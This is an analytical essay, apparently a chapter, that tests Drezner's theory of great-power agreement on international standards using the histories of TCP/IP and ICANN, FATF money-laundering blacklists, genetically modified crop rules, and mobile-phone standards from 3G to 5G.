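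The ITU was the obvious body to do this work, but each member state has one vote there, so weaker states could block proposals. Drezner writes that when the ITU threatened to be a problem, the United States and the EU created ICANN. In *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, Drezner (2022) adds that harmonised standards usually rest on both private bodies such as ICANN and organisations with universal membership such as the ITU.

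These statements are hard to reconcile. If other states broadly agreed with the great powers, there was little reason to avoid the ITU. If they didn't, ICANN looks more like a club standard. The protocols may belong in the harmonised category and control of names in another.

The United States certainly had the means to delegate and supervise. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* notes that the early root servers, backbone providers and domain administrators were largely on American soil and subject to American law. This is good evidence of American power, but little evidence of agreement with Europe.

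### Mueller's objections

Mueller's essay for the Internet Governance Project accuses Drezner of distorting the history of TCP/IP to find state power in it. In Mueller's account, university and private-sector researchers, working across borders, wrote better standards and software than their rivals, and private users adopted them until the network was large enough to attract everyone else. Many of the developers had government funding, but he says TCP/IP progressed just as often in spite of official American policy.

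A dispute in 1992 supports his view of who made the decisions. The internet was running short of addresses, and some of its leading engineers proposed borrowing a protocol from OSI. According to IEEE Spectrum, hundreds of their colleagues protested and removed them. Dave Crocker, who sat on the engineers' steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply (Crocker, 2013). He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and says people were angry because leaders chose it before the community had finished its evaluation. Neither account describes governments taking part in the decision.

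Mueller also objects that the great powers disagreed. The Europeans and the ITU, which he says they dominated, adamantly opposed TCP/IP, and the United States only partly supported it. By Drezner's own typology, that should have produced rival standards. The American orders in favour of OSI complicate this objection, because they mean the great powers did agree on paper. But they weaken Drezner's position further, because the powers officially agreed on OSI, which the market abandoned.

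Mueller says the United States acted alone on ICANN. The Europeans won minor concessions and had no real choice but to accept the rest. The Internet Society had at least as much influence as the EU. After the US government published its first plan, the society lobbied for a private corporation that would make the key policy decisions itself, and Mueller credits it with changing American policymakers' minds. He sees the later quarrel at the World Summit as proof that Europe had never been a satisfied partner. The quarrel also gave the EU a reason to build an alternative root, but the EU did not build one.

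He also thinks that Drezner confuses the IETF's work, which is writing technical standards, with ICANN's, which is assigning scarce resources. Firms and civil society groups can argue their case inside ICANN without going through a government, so Drezner is wrong to treat political voice as something that counts only within states. Despite its oversight of ICANN, Washington could not overrule ICANN's decisions at will, because the firms that had invested time and money in making them would have left. Nor could it easily take the subject to another body, because ICANN was an American creation.

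Mueller therefore argues that Drezner's theory, which compares preferences at one moment, overlooks path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. States had let a single internet grow, and once commerce depended on it, none was willing to endanger it, "not even the Bush administration".

### How one standard can win without an agreement

A product has a network effect when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. A hypothetical example shows how this effect can decide which standard firms choose. Suppose OSI is the better design, worth 5 more than TCP/IP to a firm that uses it alone, but costs 3 more to install. Suppose also that each other firm reachable on the same network adds 0.1 to the value of joining. OSI then has a net advantage of 2, so a new firm chooses TCP/IP once it has over 20 more users than OSI.

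If TCP/IP leads by 60 firms, the newcomer gains 4 more by choosing it over OSI. By joining, it raises the lead to 61 and the next firm's gain to 4.1. Each firm considers only its own gain, yet all of them end up on one network, which may have the worse design. This is called lock-in, and it can persist even if every firm would prefer OSI, because a firm that switches alone loses contact with the rest.

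Governments can still decide such a race if they act early. If TCP/IP led by 60, an order that put 100 new agencies on OSI would give OSI a lead of 40, and the next firm would gain 6 by following them. If TCP/IP led by 1,000, the same order would leave it 900 ahead, and the next firm would still choose it. The Commerce Department's order took effect in 1990, after the free software had been spreading for years. ARPA's switch to TCP/IP in 1983 probably did far more, because the network was still small.

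Participants disagree about whether quality or timing mattered more to TCP/IP's success. Noel Chiappa argues in a mailing-list exchange that TCP/IP succeeded mainly because of its installed base. Bennett (2011), in *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet*, replies that the internet "won by default", because a network that barely works is vastly better than none. Mueller stresses technical superiority in his essay, but in the Internet Governance Project's *Do we need a new generation of Internet standards?* (2020) he says the internet succeeded by creating global compatibility at a critical time. These explanations are compatible, since working software built the early lead.

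Network effects don't produce a single world standard for every technology. Hart describes how Japan, Europe and the United States ended up with three incompatible standards for digital television. A viewer in Paris loses nothing if televisions in Tokyo use another signal, but she loses a great deal if her computer can't connect to computers there.

### What the theory can absorb

Drezner's theory can easily account for the private bodies, since a great power may delegate work to engineers and still care about the result. The absence of a rival root is also less of a problem for the theory than Mueller supposes, because Europe disliked American control but would have disliked a split internet more. In the theory's terms, a single root under American oversight was still inside the bargaining core, and the EU was arguing over who should control it. The end of the contract in 2016 also fits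 the theory, because Washington set the terms of its exit and excluded the ITU.

TCP/IP's victory is harder to explain with Drezner's model. In the worked example, a great power at position 10 accepts a standard at 0 only if the benefit B is at least 10. Network effects make B grow with the number of users, so Europe could oppose TCP/IP at first and later accept it without any negotiation. Europe's adjustment costs also stayed low, because OSI had produced many documents but relatively few working networks to replace. A researcher looking back from 2007 would find large gains and low adjustment costs, as Drezner did. But much of the gain came from the spread of TCP/IP, so it can't fully explain why TCP/IP spread.

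This history counts against the claim that nothing works without an agreement between the great powers, because no bargain between two of them produced the convergence on TCP/IP. The claim holds if "agreement" includes accepting what has already happened, but then it explains little. Mueller goes too far in the other direction when he says that the convergence had almost nothing to do with deliberate state power. One great power paid for the protocol, subsidised its software and forced its first users to adopt it.

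### Chinese proposals at the ITU

China has since become a great power that could want a different standard. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU to design a new protocol system, which Huawei called "New IP". Its supporters said future services such as remote surgery and holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery times and more flexible addresses.

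Many Western observers saw it as a political project. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, Alex Mueller and Yoo (2023) describe a prevailing view that Beijing wants to replace the internet's liberal foundations with alternatives friendlier to authoritarian governments. Milton Mueller's calmer article for the Internet Governance Project, *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020), argues that a country whose technical capacity approaches America's will naturally want to influence global standards.

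The technical objection was that New IP would not work with existing addresses. The Internet Society (2020) warned that it would probably create several networks unable to communicate with one another, and the IETF also raised concerns about compatibility. The European telecom operators' association raised a financial objection, telling the ITU in December 2020 that operators might have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. Europe's telephone monopolies had resisted the internet's design in the 1970s to protect their existing business, and their successors were now defending it for the same reason.

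That month two ITU study groups refused to take up New IP and stopped discussing it until at least March 2022. By then Huawei had renamed the idea "Future Vertical Communication Networks", and parts of it had returned as separate proposals during 2021, according to the Internet Society. The ITU's 2024 standards assembly made no comparable change. According to the Internet Society's *ITU-T WTSA 2024* (2024), the assembly revised its resolution on names, numbers and addresses mainly to acknowledge newer services such as connected devices and eSIMs.

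The proposals have therefore not produced a rival standard. China censors what its users can see, but *Will China reinvent the Internet?*, published by The China Story, notes that its networks remain compatible with the global internet and that the Communist Party has a strong interest in keeping them compatible. Drezner could reasonably say that all three great powers still prefer one internet to several. Lock-in would also predict a single internet, and it explains why even improvements without a geopolitical rival spread slowly. The internet's own engineers defined IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, in 1996 to provide more addresses, but it carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum.

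## Money-laundering rules

A country can profit from lax rules against money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income. A small financial centre that doesn't ask customers where their money came from attracts deposits and fees, while most of the harm from the underlying crimes falls on other countries. Stricter rules elsewhere make the lax centre even more attractive to criminals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a common standard needs someone to punish the states that ignore it. Nobody had to punish networks that refused TCP/IP, because they cut themselves off from everyone else.

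Since 2000, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has tried to get countries to strengthen weak money-laundering controls by publishing their names. Its rules are Drezner's example of a club standard.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the president of the European Commission founded the FATF at the G7's Paris summit in July 1989. They were mainly worried about the spread of illegal drugs and the laundering of the profits, according to the chapter *International Legal Sources III*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, lists eight more founding members: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The FATF now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task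 Force*, and reaches other countries through regional groups.

In 1990 the FATF published 40 Recommendations, which remain its main standard. They are not a treaty, so each government has to put them into national law. Among other things, they require banks to establish who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The FATF at first dealt only with drug money. It extended its work to the proceeds of all serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI, recounts in *FATF*.

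Members check each other's compliance through mutual evaluations, in which officials from several countries review another country's laws and institutions. For Canada's latest evaluation, officials from six members and a regional body spent three weeks in the country in November 2025. They held over 80 sessions with roughly 700 people and produced a 400-page report, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026).

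For its first decade the FATF relied on such reviews and on peer pressure, and its members rejected the idea of a blacklist. But peer pressure works poorly on non-member countries that earn money from lax rules.

### The list of non-cooperative countries

In February 2000 the FATF began to review non-member countries, whether or not they had asked for it. The FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes the procedure. Members chose whom to review based on their own experience. Officials from member governments then compared each country's laws with 25 criteria and drafted a report. The country could comment on the draft and argue its case in person, but the FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, made the decision.

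The FATF examined 47 countries and territories in two rounds. It listed 15 as non-cooperative in 2000 and another 8 in 2001, and removed the last of them in October 2006, so all of them satisfied the FATF within about six years. Most of the legal changes must have come sooner, since a country had to fix its deficiencies before it could leave the list. This record looks impressive, although the FATF was judging the success of its own campaign.

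The FATF now keeps two lists. The grey list contains countries that have committed to "resolve swiftly the identified strategic deficiencies" by agreed deadlines (FATF, 2026). The black list contains countries with more serious deficiencies. The FATF asks other governments to require extra checks on transactions with these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting business with them.

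Listing is common. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, counts 78 countries that the FATF listed at least once between 2000 and 2017. The June 2026 grey list had 22 entries, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and Venezuela (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18. Each first had to complete an action plan and then pass an inspection visit (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

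### Why a small body

Drezner argues that clubs were used in finance because strict rules were costly for developing countries. His explanation begins with the crises of the 1990s, so it can't account for the founding of the FATF in 1989. It fits the FATF's list from 2000 better, because by then the members wanted to change the behaviour of countries that had good reasons to object.

The FATF allowed the 47 countries under review only to comment. In a body with universal membership, they could have voted on the criteria and traded votes with each other to soften the reports.

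A small body without a treaty can also change its rules quickly, because no parliament has to ratify the change. The FATF did this when it expanded into terrorist financing after 2001. Financial regulators already worked without a treaty in the Basel Committee and similar networks. Newman and Posner point out that the IMF never became the main forum for financial regulation.

Not all of the FATF's founders were natural supporters of strict rules. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria were known for bank secrecy. Unlike smaller centres, they could negotiate the rules as members instead of opposing them from outside.

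### How listing hurts

The FATF cannot fine a country or block a payment. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors punish countries instead. She describes how they may restrict a country's access to capital when a credible organisation marks it as risky, which gives its government a reason to change policy.

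Much of this pressure passes through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf. A bank in a small country usually can't pay dollars to an American supplier directly, so it uses an account at a larger bank that can. Suppose the larger bank earns $200,000 a year from that account and spends $150,000 on checking the payments. If a listing leads it to check more thoroughly and spend $250,000, the account loses $50,000 a year. The larger bank will probably raise its fees or close the account, although no law requires it to. Importers, exporters and families who receive money from abroad then pay more for each transfer, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform. The government passes the laws the FATF asked for, inspectors confirm the changes, and the FATF removes the country from the list.

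This is the exclusion penalty from the worked example, and private banks impose most of it. Banks are cautious partly because governments punish them for mistakes. TD Bank, for example, paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after it processed more than $400 million linked to a laundering network without promptly reporting the suspicious activity, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

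Grey-listing has modest formal consequences by comparison. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that it does not require American banks to run extra checks on every customer connected to the country. Their duties come from American law, which requires them to consider a foreign country's money-laundering controls when they hold accounts for its banks. The list therefore gets much of its force from the law of one very large market, the United States.

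### Measuring the penalty

It is hard to measure how much listing harms a country, because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and weak institutions may put investors off even without a listing.

Kida and Paetzold tried to separate the two effects with quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their main analysis covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on a list. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and many combinations of these. They chose among these with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find predictors of capital flows and again to find predictors of listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for all the variables selected in either run.

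One study found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF listed a country (95 percent confidence interval: about 4.6 to 10.5 percent). Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 percent of GDP. Only a quarter of the emerging economies in the study's data had a larger quarterly drop during the global financial crisis.

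The size of the drop depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as the listing. The main estimate uses three quarters on either side. Using one gives a drop of 4.8 percent of GDP, and using four gives 8.2 percent. Wider windows capture slow reactions but also unrelated events. Listings also make up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual countries could influence the result.

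Lagarda and Verastegui estimated only how much the formal decision adds to what banks have already done during the evaluation. They combined a similar statistical method with a comparison of flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million on Kida and Paetzold's main estimate. Their estimate is probably lower partly because it deliberately excludes the reaction of banks that expected the listing.

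They also found that delisting restored only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because banks rebuild correspondent relationships more slowly than they end them. This partial recovery weakens the reward for leaving the list but gives countries not yet listed a stronger reason to reform early.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), however, question whether markets penalise listed countries at all in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. In later work they found no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks have better information than the FATF's lists provide, because specialist companies sell them up-to-date risk profiles of individual clients. Banks also have to consult many other lists, which often conflict.

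Earlier studies were divided too. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and another study that found listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments. On the whole, the evidence suggests that listed countries lose some inflows, but the size of the loss is uncertain and one good set of tests found no effect.

Drezner's mechanism could work even if listed countries lost little. A government decides whether to reform before it knows how much listing will hurt it, so a widespread belief in the penalty may be enough. Case-Ruchala and Nance think this is roughly what happens and call the belief a "rational myth". The countries with the most to lose may also reform early enough to avoid the list, and studies of listed countries would then miss much of the threat's effect. But a threat that rests mainly on belief could lose its force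 once enough governments notice that little happens to listed countries.

### Laws that nobody applies

A government can make money laundering a crime in a single vote, but applying the law is much harder because it requires trained investigators, honest courts and supervisors willing to penalise local banks. Complying formally without applying the rules is known as mock compliance, and it is an obvious temptation for a state that never wanted the standard.

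Suppose an outsider loses 6 by complying fully, of which 1 comes from passing the laws. If inspectors check only its laws, the outsider can pass them, ignore them and avoid the penalty, losing just 1. If inspectors also examine practice and impose a penalty of 8 on any state they catch, pretending saves 5 but risks 8. A state that cares only about its expected loss will then pretend unless the chance of detection is at least five in eight, or about 63 percent.

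The FATF changed its evaluations to deal with this problem. Its 2013 methodology added a rating for effectiveness to the older check of laws, and a 2022 update gave effectiveness more weight. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), evaluators assess technical compliance by checking whether a country has the laws, institutions and powers that each Recommendation requires. They assess effectiveness by judging how far the country achieves 11 practical goals, rating each as high, substantial, moderate or low.

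The two ratings can differ even in a rich country with capable institutions. Canada's 2026 report found moderate or major shortcomings in its laws on only 4 of the 40 Recommendations, down from 11 in 2016. But Canada got only a moderate rating on 5 of the 11 practical goals, which means it needs major improvements there. Prosecutions for money laundering and the recovery of criminal assets were among its weak points.

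The results are much worse in poor countries. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF president Giles Thomson said that evaluators had given the lowest effectiveness rating to 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries. This shows that the standard has had little practical effect there, but not that governments are only pretending to comply, because many lack the staff and money to do what their laws require. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries so that they can start with the most important reforms.

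Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern financial flows, not whether listing reduces money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in repeated rounds of superficial compliance. The theory's prediction therefore held for the laws, since outsiders adopted a standard they had not written. It held much less clearly for how governments apply those laws.

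### When exclusion is credible

The threat of exclusion works only if the club controls a chokepoint, something outsiders can't do without. For money-laundering rules, the chokepoint is access to dollar payments and to the large banks that handle them. The threat is weak against a country that has already lost this access. Iran and North Korea, both under heavy sanctions, were on the FATF's black list in February 2021 and still on it in October 2026. Some proposals to certify jurisdictions for AI use the FATF as a model, and they would need a chokepoint of their own.

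The club must also be able to tell whether a country complies. The early list suited this because anyone can compare a law with 25 written criteria. Judging whether supervisors and courts do their work takes far longer and leaves more room for argument, so the threat works better for changing laws than practice.

Finally, the largest markets have to agree, or a listed country can take its business to one that ignores the list. The United States and the main European economies were in the FATF from the start, and China joined in 2007. None of them has set up a rival standard for listed countries to join.

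The great powers can agree on these rules without following all of them. On 11 August 2026 the US Treasury permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their real owners and said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). The FATF's evaluation of the United States, published that December, criticised it for making it hard to identify who owns its companies. The evaluation also noted that comprehensive rules still do not cover lawyers, accountants and estate agents.

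The FATF put the United States under enhanced follow-up, a much milder measure than grey-listing, and gave it three years to correct the main deficiencies. The milder treatment may reflect the country's record rather than favouritism. ABC Color reports that the United States scored high or substantial on 9 of the 11 practical goals and obtained 6,441 convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025. But grey-listing would be a weak threat against the United States anyway, because the penalty depends largely on access to American banks.

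## Modified crops and third-generation mobile phones

The United States and the EU could press their money-laundering rules on smaller states because they agreed with each other. They have never agreed on genetically modified crops, and neither can deny the other access to anything essential. Their rules on these crops have differed since the 1990s, and Drezner uses them as his example of rival standards. Mobile phone standards split in a similar way around 2000, when the industry built three incompatible third-generation (3G) systems, but the next generation of equipment ended that split.

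### Two rules for the same maize

Scientists create genetically modified crops by altering a plant's DNA directly, usually by adding a gene from another species. Most of these crops survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide.

American regulators judge the product, so if modified maize is substantially the same as ordinary maize, they apply the same rules to both, a principle called "substantial equivalence". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), a food made from an approved crop needed a label only if it differed in substance, for example by containing a new allergen. A 2016 law now requires a disclosure on many modified foods, but the disclosure does not affect whether a crop may be sold.

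The EU also considers the process used to make a crop. Each modified crop needs its own authorisation, and member governments vote on it after the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. Since 2004 the EU has required labels on food and animal feed made from these crops, even if no trace of the modification remains. Oil from modified soya can be chemically identical to other soya oil, so inspectors have to rely on records that trace the beans from farm to shop. A product needs no label if it accidentally contains up to 0.9 percent of an approved modified crop. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed don't need labels either.

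By 2009, modified varieties covered 85 percent of American maize fields and 91 percent of soya fields, and American grain handlers did not separate them from other varieties. To satisfy the EU, they would have needed separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, or very careful cleaning between loads. After the EU stopped approving new modified varieties in 1998, American maize exports to the EU fell from an average of about $300 million a year to less than a tenth of that. To recover those sales, the industry would have had to reorganise how it handled a harvest that it sold mostly at home.

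European governments faced different pressures. Two food scares had weakened trust in food regulators, though neither involved modified crops. During the 1990s British authorities insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, until evidence in 1996 linked it to a human illness. In 1999 high levels of dioxin turned up in Belgian meat and eggs. Groups such as Greenpeace also campaigned against modified crops on environmental grounds. The Congressional Research Service reports, however, that European feed traders wanted looser limits, because their suppliers in Argentina and Brazil could not guarantee that shipments contained only varieties approved in the EU.

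In his Cato Unbound essay, Drezner counts farmers, biotechnology firms and consumers among the groups that can't easily leave a market. He concludes that the United States and the European Union had no bargaining core, meaning no common rule that both would have preferred to keeping their own. The gain from a common rule was also modest, because it would have made trade cheaper, but a shopper in Spain doesn't benefit from Americans eating the same kind of grain.

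### The WTO and the Cartagena Protocol

The United States and the EU each preferred the forum whose rules suited its position. The United States favoured the WTO, whose agreement on food safety and plant health requires governments to base restrictions on science and a risk assessment. The EU favoured the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000 under the UN's biodiversity convention. The protocol requires the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for planting, and allows that country to refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. Grain for food or feed follows a lighter procedure. A ban on a crop because its long-term effects are unknown is therefore hard to defend at the WTO but much easier to defend under the protocol.

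In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina began a WTO case against the EU's halt on approvals and against bans in six member states. The EU cited the protocol to defend the national bans. According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel set the protocol aside because none of the three complainants had joined it.

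In September 2006 the panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" for 24 of 27 products, and that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified crops are safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal, and the complaint had not covered labelling. The EU did not appeal. It said the findings on its halt to approvals would have no practical impact because it had approved a modified maize for human consumption in 2004.

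What followed mostly matched the EU's forecast. The United States asked for permission to impose sanctions, the EU objected, and the matter went to arbitration (WTO, 2008). By 2010 the United States had still not retaliated, and Canada and Argentina had settled in return for regular talks with the European Commission. The EU had by then approved only two modified crops for cultivation in twelve years, a maize and a potato for industrial starch. Since 2015 EU law has also let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops on their own territory, so they no longer need to prove a danger to keep such crops out of their fields.

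The case remains on the WTO's agenda. In April 2026 the American delegation complained that the Commission had authorised only two products so far that year, according to the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The EU answers that the ruling does not cover its approval system, and repeated this in the *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. According to the same statement, member states produced "no opinion" on several crops in June and July, meaning there was no sufficient majority for or against. The Commission may then decide alone, and it authorised one group of crops on 29 June. The EU lets in a good deal of modified feed, though slowly, and its farmers grow very little of it.

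### How other countries divided

Drezner says the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules, and in his 2005 article he attributes the split to the great powers' competition for allies. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict modified crops. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a shortage in 2002, citing health as a reason, though it also had exports to Europe to protect. Canada, Argentina and later Brazil planted modified crops on a large scale.

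Argentina and Brazil also show that the two camps were less separate than the theory's table implies. They grew crops under rules closer to the American ones and sold much of the harvest to Europe as feed. For years Argentina held back varieties that the EU had not yet approved. China has its own approval and labelling system, and from late 2013 it rejected American maize containing a variety it had not approved. Exporters could accept this arrangement because each importing government enforced its own rule at its border. Drezner's prediction of rival standards holds, but many countries chose their rules separately for each crop and customer.

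### Gene editing and the EU's 2026 law

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fall under the law on genetically modified organisms. The ruling was hard to enforce because no laboratory test can distinguish a conventional plant from one in which breeders have edited a few letters of DNA in a way that could also happen naturally. The EU changed the law on 17 June 2026. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

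The law covers two methods. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding material from another species. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from a plant that breeders could have crossed with it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutagenesis, this means that:

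- each change inserts or replaces no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or deletes any number of them;
- no stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has more than three such changes;
- the plant has no more than 20 changes for each full set of chromosomes.

Maize has two sets of chromosomes, so it can have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six sets and can have up to 120. Once authorities verify that a plant meets the test, they treat it like a conventional one, except that its seed needs a label and organic farmers may not use it. Food made from it does not need a label. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need authorisation and labels.

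Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU rules on modified organisms in three decades, which seems fair for edited plants. The change brings the EU much closer to the American principle, and AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes it as a model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that European farm organisations wanted it too. Consumer groups objected. Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe told AgNavigator that the law would create "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability. The final text does keep the label on seed.

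The law changes little in the old dispute. Crops with genes from species that could not have crossed with them stay under the 2001 rules. Edited plants can't enter category 1 if their developers meant them to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that American farmers mostly plant. The method also still matters, because only the two listed techniques qualify. On the scale used in the worked example, the EU has moved towards the United States on one new class of plants but has not moved on the crops that started the dispute.

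### Three systems for the third generation

Mobile networks also had rival standards before 3G. The main European system, GSM, opened in 1991 and gave each phone on a channel its own time slots. In the mid-1990s the American company Qualcomm launched a different system, cdmaOne. It used code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once and the receiver uses a code to pick out each one. CDMA suited the faster data services planned for 3G, so all three main 3G systems used it, and Qualcomm held important patents on it.

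| System | Main backers | How it worked | What it offered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-CDMA | Ericsson, Nokia, Japan's NTT DoCoMo and most GSM operators | A new, wide radio channel connected to an updated GSM core network | GSM operators could keep much of their network, and European and Japanese firms held many of the patents |
| cdma2000 | Qualcomm and operators in the United States and South Korea | Narrower channels that worked with existing cdmaOne networks | Operators could upgrade in stages, and Qualcomm earned royalties |
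| TD-SCDMA | The Chinese government, the state-owned firm Datang, and Siemens | One frequency for both directions, in alternating time slots | Chinese firms would hold patents and depend less on foreign ones |

In January 1998 ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, chose W-CDMA as its main 3G system. Qualcomm threatened to refuse to license its patents unless the design became more compatible with cdma2000, the system it backed, and the American government complained that Europe was shutting out competing technology. The dispute eased in March 1999, when Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their lawsuits, licensed each other's patents and agreed to support a family of three CDMA systems. In 2000 the ITU approved five radio systems, including those three, under the single name IMT-2000. The world nominally had one 3G standard, but a phone built only for W-CDMA could not connect to a cdma2000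 network.

The United States let operators choose their standard. Verizon and Sprint built cdma2000 networks, while the companies that became AT&T Mobility and T-Mobile went from GSM to W-CDMA. The American "side" therefore consisted largely of one company and the operators that had already invested in its technology. This fits Drezner's theory only loosely, because the great powers in his theory are governments.

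China's choice was much more a government decision. After the country joined the WTO in 2001, foreign technical standards and patent fees reduced its exporters' profits, and the government began to promote standards based on Chinese patents. It waited until January 2009 to license 3G, more than seven years after NTT DoCoMo opened its W-CDMA service in Japan, and the delay gave TD-SCDMA time to mature. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, W-CDMA to China Unicom and cdma2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, but hardly any operator abroad adopted TD-SCDMA. Most observers judge it a costly failure, though it taught Chinese firms how to work in standards bodies.

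### One family for the fourth and fifth generations

The engineers who continued W-CDMA worked in 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia. Its fourth-generation system, LTE, opened commercially in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009. Verizon had chosen LTE in 2007, although its existing network used cdma2000. GSM and its successors already had most of the world's mobile subscribers, so an operator outside that family had fewer phones to choose from and fewer roaming partners. Qualcomm abandoned its own fourth-generation design in November 2008. WiMAX, a computer-industry competitor backed by Intel, lasted a few years longer before its main American operator also turned to LTE.

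China adopted LTE without abandoning all its earlier work. LTE can send and receive on separate frequencies, as W-CDMA did, or alternate between sending and receiving on one frequency, as TD-SCDMA did. Chinese firms helped to develop the alternating version, and China licensed it in December 2013, before it licensed the other version. Manufacturers could support both versions on one chip.

In the fifth generation, the engineers again divided the technical choices among companies. In 2016 they had to choose methods for correcting errors in radio signals. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm and others backed LDPC. 3GPP used polar codes for control signals and LDPC for users' data, and it finished the first 5G specification in December 2017. India later won ITU approval for its own variant, 5Gi, and then merged it into the 3GPP standard.

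The common standard has survived a dispute over Huawei's equipment. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and several governments barred it from their 5G networks. American firms were unsure whether they could still attend technical meetings with Huawei, so in June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let them share technology for standards work. The US government wanted to keep Huawei out of its networks without losing influence over a standard that Huawei would help write anyway.

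### Why the phones converged and the crops did not

Switching to a common standard costs a phone operator less towards the end of each network generation, when its old equipment has lost most of its value. Suppose a network costs $10 billion, lasts ten years and loses value evenly, and that joining the common standard would bring the operator $2 billion. After three years, switching would mean scrapping equipment still worth $7 billion, so the operator keeps its existing standard. After nine years, the equipment is worth only $1 billion, so the operator switches, even if its opinion of the two standards has not changed.

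Patents caused much of the divergence in 3G, but companies can settle a patent dispute with money. Suppose a common standard is worth 4 to each of two companies, and the one that owns the patents asks the other for 5. The second company would lose 1 by joining, so it builds a rival standard and neither gains. At a royalty of 2, the owner gets 6 and the other gets 2. The common standard would be worth 8 in total at either royalty, because a royalty only moves money between the companies. Replacing a country's wall sockets, by contrast, destroys value that no contract can restore.

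Most of these settlements were licences between pairs of companies. Some owners formed patent pools, which license many companies' patents as one package, but the biggest holders, such as Qualcomm, mostly kept to separate deals. Cross-licences help most when each side has patents the other needs, and by the time of 5G Chinese firms had many such patents. China therefore went from opposing royalties to supporting them, although it still wants them low because its manufacturers earn their money by selling in large volumes.

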